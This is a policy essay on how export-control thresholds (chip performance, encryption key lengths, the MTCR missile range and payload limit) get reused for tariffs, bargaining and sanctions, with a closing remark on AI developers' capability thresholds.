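# How Safety and Security Thresholds Get Reused in Trade Policy and Sanctions, and What That Means for AI

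## What a control list or capability threshold is, and how one can be reused

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or technical knowledge may leave a country only with the government's permission. The hard cases mostly concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses, such as machine tools, fermenters and fast computer chips. Governments publish control lists of these items. Many entries set a numerical threshold, because a chip, for example, is a concern only if it is fast enough. An exporter whose chip reaches the threshold needs a licence. Officials choose the threshold with some danger in mind, but once it is in a public regulation, other officials can reuse it for a different purpose, such as setting a tax or winning a concession in a trade negotiation.

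That happened in January 2026, when President Trump put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips. To define the group, the drafters took a measure of speed from the export rules. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs dual-use export controls, had been using it to decide which AI chips needed a licence. The tariff's annex, in the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), follows the BIS definition so closely that it includes the same worked example of how a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800. That is a figure at which licensing starts on the export list, but it has no effect in the tariff, which doesn't apply to chips with a TPP of 14,000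 or less.

### How a control list works

BIS lists the dual-use items it controls on the Commerce Control List, which is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting such items. Weapons fall under a different statute, the Arms Export Control Act. Each entry has a code. The code for AI chips is 3A090, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components.

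The top tier of the entry, as set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 600 × 8 = 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The tier also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this second limit, a buyer could get the same computing power by wiring together many small, efficient chips.

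An entry also lists a reason for control and the destinations it covers. The stated reasons for 3A090 are regional stability and anti-terrorism. In the 2025 version, the fastest chips needed a licence for every country, while a slower tier needed one only for certain groups of countries, including states under a US arms embargo, such as China. Licence exceptions let some shipments through without an individual application, and fast chips not designed or marketed for data centres could qualify for one.

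The outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal and the applicant has to persuade them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Exporters had to meet conditions, such as a test by an independent American laboratory and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold in the United States. The bureau did not change the 3A090 limits, so these chips still needed a licence, and only the likely answer changed. It expected about 100 more applications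 a year, since firms are more willing to apply when refusal is not the starting point.

BIS also has powers beyond the numerical thresholds in its list. It can use an is-informed letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without issuing a public rule. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, so a conversation in a California laboratory can require a licence.

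Outsiders have little say in U.S. export controls. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* traces this to the Export Control Act of 1949, in which Congress gave the executive branch broad authority over what to control, largely exempted its rules from public comment, and left courts little power to review them. BIS still used the exemption from public comment for its January 2026 rule. A published threshold is therefore one of the few parts of the system that a company or a foreign government can check for itself.

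Tariffs and sanctions work differently. A tariff is a tax on imported goods, and customs officers ordinarily collect it without asking how the buyer intends to use them. The January chip tariff is an exception because it exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research and several other domestic uses. That leaves chips not intended for use in the United States, as the law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. With sanctions, a government names a country, company or person and forbids some or all dealings with it, usually to punish or change the target's conduct.

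The legal bases for tariffs, export controls and sanctions overlap a good deal. President Trump imposed the chip tariff under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017), the last extension of the 1979 export law expired in August 2001, and presidents kept export licensing going for years by declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Most US sanctions programmes rest on the same Act.

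### Where the lists came from

In November 1949 the United States and its West European allies agreed on a common approach to restricting sales to the Communist states. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work at the start of 1950. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter from the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, CoCom had no treaty, probably no written agreement of any kind, and no power to enforce its decisions, which had to be unanimous and which the members kept secret. At first, American aid held it together. In 1949 the US gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. Under a 1951 law, the Battle Act, the US could cut off aid to an ally that sold embargoed goods, though it never did.

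CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods, and its members argued most about the industrial list, which held the dual-use items. According to one estimate in the 1979 chapter, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 170 items by August 1954 and 118 by July 1958. Changes in how dangerous the goods were do not explain these swings. The chapter attributes them partly to relations with the Soviet bloc and partly to European members who wanted to trade with it.

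Members could also ask for one-off exceptions to the list. The value of the exceptions CoCom approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States accounted for roughly half of them by number, despite its reputation as the strictest member, partly because American firms led the world in computers, which appeared often on the embargo list.

CoCom closed on 31 March 1994, but its members agreed to keep using its lists as the basis for national controls until they had new ones, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the body that replaced it. The new lists, drawn up by 33 founding states including Russia, came into use in November 1996. By then the aim had changed from denying technology to the East to limiting the spread of conventional arms and dual-use goods that could destabilise a region. So for two and a half years governments applied lists that their predecessors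 had written against Moscow to a quite different problem. They didn't need a hidden motive to do this, because a control list takes years of technical negotiation to write, and officials who need one in a hurry will use the one they have.

Wassenaar is one of four main supplier groups, informal bodies of exporting states that agree on common control lists. The Nuclear Suppliers Group dates from the 1970s, the Australia Group (chemical and biological materials) from 1985 and the Missile Technology Control Regime from 1987. Each member writes the common list into its own law and issues its own licences, so two members with the same list can treat the same customer differently.

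### What US export controls are for

In the United States, using a control list for strategic or commercial ends is often not a departure from its purpose, because Congress never gave export controls a single purpose. Just after the Second World War, the government used them mainly to keep scarce chemicals, raw materials and food from leaving the country. The 1949 Act's three aims were to relieve shortages, support foreign policy and protect national security. In 1962 Congress extended the controls to exports that could add to the "military or economic potential" of hostile nations, which Wallerstein and Snyder read as an opening for more direct economic warfare. The 1979 Act had separate sections for national security, foreign policy and short supply, as the contents of the U.S. Code's *Export Regulation* chapter show.

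The current law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lists more purposes. Its statement of policy, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, covers weapons proliferation and terrorism, but also preserving American military superiority, strengthening the defence industrial base and protecting human rights. Congress added that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science, technology and manufacturing, so an official who changes a chip limit to protect that lead is acting on a goal Congress set.

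Short supply is not in the 2018 statement, but a similar concern returned in the January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order. BIS defended the condition on national security grounds. Revenue is not in the statement either, and its absence is harder to reconcile with later policy. According to a legal note on JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia's H200 AI chip could be exported to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government.

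### Four routes of reuse

Reuse means applying a list, threshold or licensing power for a purpose other than addressing the risk it was written for. It takes four main forms.

The simplest form of reuse is copying, where officials write a list or number from one rule into another with a different aim, as the tariff's drafters did with TPP. Officials can also redraw the list itself, widening, narrowing or moving it to suit an economic or strategic aim. CoCom's European members, for example, pressed for a shorter embargo list so that they could sell more to the East.

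Officials can bargain without changing the control list by granting a licence or an exemption in return for a concession unrelated to the risk. The Nixon administration called its version "linkage". It offered looser controls on non-strategic trade to encourage changes in Soviet behaviour, at a time when one of the main American complaints was Moscow's refusal to let more Jews emigrate.

Discretionary licensing, in which officials grant, delay or refuse permission without applying a published threshold, is the hardest to document because officials need not give a reason for a delay. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*, reported that Solidigm, a subsidiary of the Korean chipmaker SK hynix, had scrapped plans for two factories in New York after struggling to get US export approval for equipment bound for its plant in Dalian, China. At the same time, the Trump administration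 was threatening SK hynix with higher tariffs unless it made more chips in the United States. The timing alone does not establish that officials used one pressure to add to the other.

The legal purposes are so broad that asking whether a use was lawful will not distinguish reuse from ordinary policy. Four other questions are more useful: what risk the threshold was meant to address, who used it later, for what aim, and whether the original risk still explains where the threshold is set. The last question matters most, because officials can describe almost any aim as national security, whereas where a threshold is set is public and open to argument.

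The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes a change that passes. BIS dropped its old measure of computer speed after the departments concerned concluded that it no longer served national security. The old measure gave similar scores to off-the-shelf machines full of cheap microprocessors and to specially built vector supercomputers, which mattered far more to a foreign military. Computer makers presumably welcomed the new measure, but the danger is enough to explain the change, so it counts as maintenance.

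The chip tariff uses total processing performance (TPP) differently from the export controls. BIS presented the chip limits as serving national security when it rewrote them in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Such a limit has a minimum but no maximum, since a faster chip is at least as worrying as a slower one. The tariff covers two narrow bands, one for a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and one between 20,800 and 21,100, each with its own range of memory bandwidth. A chip with a TPP above both bands is not tariffed. The tariff and the export rule issued the same month share only the measure, although Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes them as having the same performance thresholds. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced*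 points out that the fact sheet accompanying the tariff named two products, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The drafters seem to have set the bands to fit them. The president did give a security reason for the tariff, dependence on foreign chip factories, but TPP was meant to track a different danger.

AI developers have been writing thresholds too. Many appear in a frontier safety framework, a policy the developer publishes, which requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches a stated level of ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Unlike the chip limits, these capability thresholds were written by companies to govern their own conduct, and no licence depends on them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has already tried to put AI models themselves on a control list. In January 2025 it created an entry, 4E091, for the weights (the learned numbers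 that make a model work) of the most advanced closed models, but that May it announced that it would rescind the rule. A threshold in a company's safety policy is at least as easy to copy as a formula for chip speed, and the developer often publishes test results that show which of its models have crossed it. An official looking for grounds to hold up a model's sale abroad could therefore take both the threshold and the evidence from the company's own publications. Developers can see this too, which gives them a reason to write their thresholds more vaguely.

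## Encryption key lengths in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the length of an encryption key often decided whether an American company could sell its software abroad. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and an eavesdropper without it can try every possible string until one works. Each added bit doubles the number of strings to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many.

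This made key length a convenient threshold for a licensing office. It is a whole number, the vendor knows it, and it determines how much work it takes to break a message, as long as nobody finds a shortcut through the cipher. Officials could also check it. The State Department sent a vendor some data and a key, the vendor ran them through its product, and the department compared the output with the correct answer. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report, describes this test. The 16-member committee that wrote it heard from officials and software firms about how the controls worked in practice.

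### What the limit protected

The controls protected signals intelligence, the National Security Agency's (NSA) interception of foreign communications. A State Department official explained, in a declaration quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would be harder to listen to if they had good American encryption. The committee also identified a second purpose. Firms had to show the government any product they wanted to export, so licensing let officials learn what the industry was building and influence it. Officials were therefore already using licensing to steer software firms before they began to bargain with it.

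Until 1996 most strong encryption was on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons. The State Department ran that list without several limits that applied to the Commerce Department's control of dual-use goods. Commerce had to decide within 120 days, courts could review its decisions, and the law required it to consider whether foreign firms already sold an equivalent product. The State Department did make exceptions. For example, banks could get encryption of any strength for money transactions, because national security officials accepted that the financial system needed it.

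Much of the control took place before anyone filed an application. National security officials told the committee that they approved nearly all applications, usually within days or a few weeks. Vendors replied that they had learned in preliminary talks which products would fail and had never applied for those. Both accounts can be true, because discretionary licensing that works this way leaves almost no record of refusals. One company was still waiting after more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had called approval a formality. Several firms would talk to the committee only in confidence because they feared that open criticism would hurt their next application.

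### The 40-bit deal

In 1992 the government agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list after a single review if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key and stopped users from altering the encryption. For key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, the agreement capped the large number used in public-key methods at 512 bits. The two limits aren't comparable, because public-key methods need much longer numbers than ordinary ciphers for the same protection. The State Department published these conditions in its newsletter, *Defense Trade News*, and could change them without asking for public comment.

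The committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and found none. Its best guess was that the limit came from political compromises among everyone involved. Many outsiders assumed that the NSA had picked a length it could break. That is plausible, but the committee pointed out that if any length the government allows must be too weak, no agreement on exports is possible.

The 40-bit limit soon looked low. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. The key protected a dummy order sent through Netscape's web browser in its secure mode. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. That machine would have needed about 15 days to try every 40-bit key and roughly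 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

Part of the trouble was that the limit stayed fixed while computers got faster. The committee assumed that computing speed doubled every 18 months at constant cost, which would mean a 40-bit key in 1996 gave about as much protection as a 37-bit key had in 1992. By leaving the number alone, officials were in effect tightening the limit every year without having to defend a new rule.

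The limit also affected Americans, although no law restricted what they could use at home. Maintaining two versions of a product was expensive, and about half of American information technology sales went to foreign customers, so many firms shipped the exportable version to everyone. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in boxes and let anyone download a weak version from the Internet. Most Americans downloaded the weak version. The FBI told the committee that export controls may have slowed the spread of encryption products within the United States.

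### Key recovery as the price of 56 bits

Police worried that suspects would use encryption to defeat lawful wiretaps and searches. The Clinton administration had said it would not ban any kind of encryption at home. Instead, it promoted key escrow, later called key recovery, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key, or another way into the data, that officials with legal authority can use. Customers had little reason to ask for this feature, but the government could use export licences to encourage firms to build it. It made its first such offer in August 1995, when it proposed easier export for software with keys of up to 64 bits if the keys were "properly escrowed".

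The offer that took effect was for 56 bits, the key length of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had endorsed since the 1970s and that banks used throughout the world. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List to the Commerce Control List* (1996), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), took effect on 30 December 1996. It moved all encryption except items designed specifically for military use to the Commerce list, and it let firms export 56-bit products without key recovery until the end of 1998. In return, a firm had to submit a business plan, with benchmarks and milestones, for developing or marketing products with key recovery. The permission lapsed every six months unless the bureau judged that the firm was keeping to its plan.

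The rules for encryption differed from those for most goods on the Commerce list. President Clinton ruled that the bureau need not consider whether foreign firms sold comparable products, and that courts could not review the question without exposing classified information. Firms got better terms for products with key recovery, which they could export at any key length to all but seven countries after one review, once the bureau had approved an agent to hold the keys.

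The Bureau of Export Administration's rule refers to firms authorised to export 56-bit products "in exchange for commitments to key recovery". This was bargaining, because the commitments did not reduce the risk the threshold was meant to address. Suppose two firms sold the same 56-bit program abroad, one with an approved plan for key recovery and one without. An NSA analyst trying to read a foreign customer's messages would face the same 72 quadrillion possible keys in either case. If 56-bit exports were too dangerous to allow, a plan for key recovery did not make them safer, and if they were tolerable, the second firm should have had a licence too.

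Most of what the government stood to gain was useful to police. The bureau defined recoverable products as those that let officials, under proper legal authority, read encrypted data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". That fits a detective with a warrant much better than an eavesdropping agency, and a foreign army was never likely to buy a system whose keys were held by an agent approved in Washington. The same rule gave the Justice Department a part in reviewing encryption licences. Firms also preferred to sell one version everywhere, so a promise made in order to export would have brought recoverable products into use in the United States as well, without the domestic law that the administration had declined to seek.

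The aim of the controls had shifted from keeping foreign messages readable to getting a particular feature into commercial software, and the 56-bit limit was useful for the second aim only because firms wanted it lifted. There is still a fair objection to calling this reuse. In his memorandum of November 1996, the president named the threat from international criminals and the safety of American citizens as reasons for the controls, so law enforcement was among the official aims by the time the bargain took effect. Key recovery is also about access to messages, so it is much closer to the original risk than a tariff or a share of revenue would be.

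A few months earlier, the committee had recommended easy export for 56-bit DES products, with a condition tied to the intelligence risk. Vendors would give the government their full technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under strict confidentiality. This would have helped the NSA understand the products it was going to encounter abroad. The committee did not make export depend on key escrow, but the administration adopted the 56-bit threshold with a different condition from the committee's.

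In FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle*, a lawyer describes an odd approval for a client whose product used two layers of encryption. The client acted as its own recovery agent and promised to remove the strong outer layer when it received a lawful request, leaving the government to decrypt the inner 40-bit layer itself. By then, officials evidently assumed they could break 40-bit encryption when they needed to.

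### Why the limits gave way

The committee had made its recommendation expecting DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, since only the most motivated and best-funded organisations could search every possible key. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, then took less than a year and spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that could do so. On 15 July 1998, the machine found a 56-bit key after 56 hours, according to O'Reilly's announcement of the book *Cracking DES* (1998). The following January, with help from nearly 100,000 ordinary computers on the Internet, it found one in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

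EFF's July machine tested 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would take about nine and a half days, and trying every 40-bit key about 12 seconds. EFF found its answer roughly a quarter of the way through the 56-bit search. Firms had promised key recovery so that they could export 56-bit products, and the result showed customers that those products were not safe against an attacker with a modest private budget. It also weakened the intelligence case for restricting them, since an agency with far more money than EFF could presumably read the traffic too. But an agency that needs days to find each 56-bit key has to choose its targets, while it could find 40-bit keys in seconds and read traffic in bulk. Officials could therefore reasonably care about the difference even if the NSA could break both.

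In September 1998 the administration said that firms exporting 56-bit products would no longer need a key recovery plan. It put this into its rules on 31 December, the day the two-year bargain over 56 bits ended. It also removed key length limits for particular customers. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) did so for banks and financial institutions in specified countries, and the bureau's December rule added American firms' foreign subsidiaries, insurance companies and medical users. Most of the products these customers bought had no key recovery. The September announcement came two months after EFF's result, though a change of this size was surely in preparation before July.

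In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to free mass-market encryption products of up to 64 bits from export controls. This relaxed the rules for American firms, but the members also removed encryption from Wassenaar's general exemption for mass-market software, so governments that had let strong mass-market encryption be exported freely now had a common limit to apply. The United States adopted the 64-bit limit in January 2000, as part of a larger liberalisation that the Federal Register (2000) presented as a benefit to electronic commerce and to American companies abroad. The encryption entries stayed on the Commerce list, and officials later used them in the sanctions against Russia.

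Industry groups had been pressing for this with large estimates of the sales at stake. The Business Software Alliance told Congress in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of American companies' revenue was at risk. The Computer Systems Policy Project estimated that in 2000 firms would have $3 billion to $6 billion of encryption sales exposed, plus $30 billion to $60 billion in sales of the computer systems around them. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey with a much lower figure of $160 million in known losses in 1993.

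The National Research Council committee could not settle the size of the affected market, and plausible estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. Lost sales were hard to count. If a foreign buyer never invites an American firm to bid, the reason may be export controls or price, and nobody records which. When a buyer goes elsewhere for a spreadsheet program, it is unclear how much of the price to count as a lost encryption sale, because people also buy the program to work with numbers. The firms supplying the figures also had an interest in large ones. The committee endorsed the low estimate of a few hundred million dollars a year, which it expected to grow quickly. It considered that enough to justify relaxing the controls but not enough to decide the matter alone, and it gave equal weight to the security of American businesses. It heard that intruders had broken into one multinational's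 office in China and apparently copied computer files. Export rules had hindered the company from encrypting the files because a Chinese company owned the site.

### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein brought the best-known legal challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence for the source code (the program as a human writes it), for an academic paper on the method and for a set of instructions in plain English. The rules that replaced the munitions regime in 1996 were milder, but they still required a licence for encryption source code on a floppy disk, though not for the same code in a printed book.

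In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which American courts rarely allow. The government had argued that code is different because it can make a computer do something. Fletcher answered that expression does not lose its protection because it also has a function. She also objected to the "boundless discretion" the rules gave officials, who faced no firm deadline once a case went to the president and no review by a judge. She argued that the system was already causing self-censorship, citing the National Research Council's finding that vendors were afraid to complain.

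On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government exempted publicly available source code from licensing in its January 2000 rules, according to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, and Bernstein had to amend his complaint to challenge the new rules. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent Peter Junger's challenge back to the lower court because the rules had since changed.

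No judgment that the encryption controls were unlawful survived on appeal, so the cases support the phrase "code is speech" less firmly than its wording suggests. They probably made the government likely enough to lose that officials preferred to remove the part of the rules most vulnerable in court. Opponents of controls still rely on the principle, and EFF invoked it in 2026 against the export order on Anthropic's models.

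### Export-grade ciphers in 2015

The web's first encryption protocols, designed in these years, included weakened "export-grade" options to comply with American export rules. These options limited key exchange to 512 bits, the cap in the 1992 deal. Browsers and servers could agree on the weak option whenever one side was an export version. After January 2000 there was little reason to keep these options, but many servers continued to support them so that old software would still work.

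In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could ask the server for export-grade encryption, and bugs in many browsers made them accept the weak key even though they had not requested it. The attacker could then break the key and read or alter the traffic. The NSA's website was among those affected. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) tracked vulnerable servers with daily scans of the Internet. On the day of the announcement, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted export-grade encryption, as did 9.6% of the million most popular domains. The share of servers soon fell to 6.5%, but the share of popular domains fell only to 8.5%.

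A related flaw, Logjam, became public that May. It affected Diffie-Hellman, a different method of key exchange, and the flaw was in the protocol itself, so an attacker did not need a buggy browser. Two computers using Diffie-Hellman rely on a large prime number that can be public. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on the prime. After a week of computing on each of the two most common 512-bit primes, the researchers could break individual connections in about 70 seconds. Of the vulnerable websites, 82% used the same prime. The attack could be used against 8.4% of the top million domains. The team's website (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) put the share at 14.8% for servers using the main protocol for sending mail.

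These percentages count servers that would have accepted weak encryption, not actual attacks. An attacker also needed a position on the network between the two sides. Server operators who left obsolete options on for 15 years deserve some of the blame, as do the programmers who wrote the bugs, but engineers had added those options only because of the licensing rules. David Adrian, one of the Logjam researchers, argued in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the rules had weakened the design of the protocols enough to harm people using modern encryption. Officials in the 1990s had weighed lost sales against lost intelligence and had not considered this kind of harm.

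### Did the controls buy time?

The best defence of the limits is that they gave the intelligence agencies several more years of traffic they could read. Intelligence officials did not expect to hold encryption back for ever. The National Research Council committee accepted a version of this argument when it recommended keeping some controls to "buy time" for the agencies to adjust. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, so its judgement carries more weight than most outside opinion.

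There is decent evidence that the controls slowed the spread of encryption. Over half of world sales in information technology came from the United States, and very few foreign firms sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found none. Critics cited a survey by Trusted Information Systems, which by March 1996 had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, US and foreign. But most of the foreign products were separate security tools, which are less convenient than encryption inside a word processor or browser, and some were poor, such as a British product that accepted one-character keys.

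It is harder to say how much of the delay the export rules caused. Supporters of the rules pointed out that much of the traffic the agencies intercepted was unencrypted, but most people in the United States weren't using encryption either, though they were free to buy it. The committee thought that indifference to security and the export rules both played a part. The comparison with the United States is also imperfect, because the rules had weakened the products sold there.

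Delaying the general use of strong encryption is also less useful if it does not affect the most important targets. Major powers used their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice, and American export rules could not restrict those. The governments Washington most wanted to eavesdrop on were also among the least likely to have scruples about pirating American software. The agencies probably gained most from ordinary commercial traffic and from less capable governments and groups. What they learned is classified, so outsiders cannot compare the gain with the losses that industry claimed.

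Leaked NSA documents offer some indirect evidence about the years after the export limits ended. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could afford the computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman with a 1024-bit prime, and that doing this for a few common primes would expose traffic to about two-thirds of the virtual private network (VPN) servers they surveyed. They judged the leaked descriptions of the agency's VPN attacks to be consistent with such a break, though this is not proof. If they are right, the NSA was still reading a good deal of traffic more than a decade after the limits were lifted, even when the key exchange used primes twice as long as the old export cap allowed.

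## The missile range and payload limit, and India's rocket engines

Unlike the encryption limits, the main threshold for missile exports has not changed since 1987. It covers rockets that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km. In 1992 the United States used it to sanction the Russian and Indian space agencies over an engine badly suited to missiles. Russia backed down in 1993 and, in the same negotiations, accepted a cap on how many commercial satellites it could launch. The threshold matches missile risk fairly well, but the satellite cap is much harder to explain that way.

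### Why 500 kg and 300 km

The threshold comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the supplier group for missiles, which the G7 countries negotiated in secret between 1983 and 1987. Its founders wanted to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. According to Bowen's *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (1997), they thought a crude nuclear warhead would weigh at least about 500 kg. The 300 km range matched strategic distances in the most compact regions where a country might use nuclear missiles, mainly the Middle East.

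A rocket that meets both figures falls into Category I, the stricter of the regime's two tiers, along with its stages, engines and guidance sets. According to the MTCR, exports of these items face a strong presumption of denial, whatever the buyer's purpose. The guidelines forbid outright only the export of factories for making Category I items. Members have more freedom to export Category II items, which include less sensitive parts and rockets that reach 300 km with a lighter load.

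The limit also applies to satellite launchers, because they use nearly the same technology as ballistic missiles. A rocket that can put half a tonne into orbit could, with a re-entry vehicle on top, deliver half a tonne to another continent. Under the guidelines, the regime is ["not designed to impede national space programs"](MTCR), provided those programmes could not contribute to delivering weapons of mass destruction. Almost any launcher could, so the assurance does little to help a country trying to buy one.

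The other G7 governments, worried about their relations with developing countries and about joint space projects, took about 18 months to accept controls on launch technology. Argentina's Condor II soon gave the American position some support. Argentina described it as a satellite launcher, and West European firms had supplied parts and expertise. In July 1988 American intelligence found that the project was meant to provide Iraq and Egypt with 200 missiles each.

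### The 1990 sanctions law

The regime has no penalties of its own, so Congress put some into US law in November 1990. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions* (2010) identifies that law as the first in the US with explicit guidelines for trade sanctions over missile proliferation.

Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, the sanctions are mandatory once the president determines that a foreign person knowingly traded in items on the regime's list that contribute to missiles in a country outside the regime. If the items are in Category I, the president must deny that person US government contracts and arms export licences for at least two years. The president must also ban imports from that person after finding that the trade contributed substantially to the other country's missiles.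 The president can waive the sanctions by determining that a waiver is essential to national security.

The law also exempts sales that a government adhering to the regime has authorised. A French company with a government licence could therefore sell India an engine without facing the sanctions that a Soviet company would face for selling the same one. The French government would still have had to overcome the regime's presumption of denial.

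### The engine contract

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted to launch its own communications satellites into geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Lifting a heavy satellite that high requires a very efficient upper stage. The most efficient stages burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and are called cryogenic because both propellants must be kept extremely cold.

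In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet space agency, for two cryogenic stages and the technology to make more in India. The contract was worth 235 crore (2.35 billion) rupees and included an option on three more stages, according to *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an opinion piece in The Week that complains that ISRO signed without considering the MTCR. Indian accounts often add that American and French companies also bid but lost to a much cheaper Soviet offer.

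The United States imposed sanctions on both agencies on 11 May 1992. The U.S. State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) lists a two-year ban on licensed American exports to them, imports from them and US government contracts with them. The department said all the regime's members had judged the deal inconsistent with the guidelines, and offered to consider a waiver if the two sides dropped the deal. It did not describe any contribution the deal had already made to Indian missiles, although the law allows the import ban only for transfers that have made a substantial contribution.

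An Indian official objected that the engines were for communications satellites. Richard Boucher, the department's deputy spokesman, replied that the purpose made no difference because the technology was virtually identical. "So you have to draw the line on the basis of technology involved," he said (Scherr 1992, *Missile Technology Sale Draws US Sanctions*).

*Ban without teeth* (Down To Earth, 1993) reports that Russian President Boris Yeltsin, visiting Delhi early in 1993, said he saw no reason to stop supplying the engines. But on 2 September that year, Russia signed a memorandum in Washington promising to abide by the regime. According to Iran Watch, the technology transfer stopped that October.

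### The satellite launch quota

On the day of the missile memorandum, Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, also signed an agreement on commercial satellite launches. Negotiations had followed a summit in June 1992, a month after the sanctions. The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative's *Guidelines for U.S. Implementation of the Agreement* (1994) explains that until the summit, US policy had barred anyone from sending a satellite with American technology to Russia for launch, which covered essentially all Western satellites. The United States could therefore offer Russia a place in the launch market by relaxing its own export controls. At the summit, President Bush made one exception, for a satellite belonging to the maritime communications body INMARSAT.

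The U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between the United States and Russia Regarding International Trade* (1993) sets out the terms, which ran to the end of 2000. Russia could launch eight main payloads to geosynchronous orbit, in addition to the INMARSAT satellite, with no more than two in any twelve months. It could also make three launches to low orbit for Iridium, a satellite telephone system. Russian prices had to be comparable to those of companies in market economies. For geosynchronous launches, a Russian bid more than 7.5% below the lowest bid from one of those companies required special consultations between the governments. If the lowest Western bid was $60 million, a Russian bid under $55.5 million would require consultations.

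Eight launches in a little over seven years was a small share of the market. In Via Satellite (2000), a member of the American negotiating team recalled about a dozen commercial launches a year and a fear that cheap, capable Russian rockets would devastate US launch companies.

At the U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing *Has the Russian Space Launch Quota Achieved Its Purpose?* (1999), John Holum of the State Department linked the quota to Russia's technology transfer to India. He testified that Russia had agreed to cancel the transfer and follow the regime's guidelines, and that the United States had agreed to let Russia launch American satellites, subject to the quota. He said the quota was meant to protect American launch companies from unfair competition and to reward Russia for its promises on missiles.

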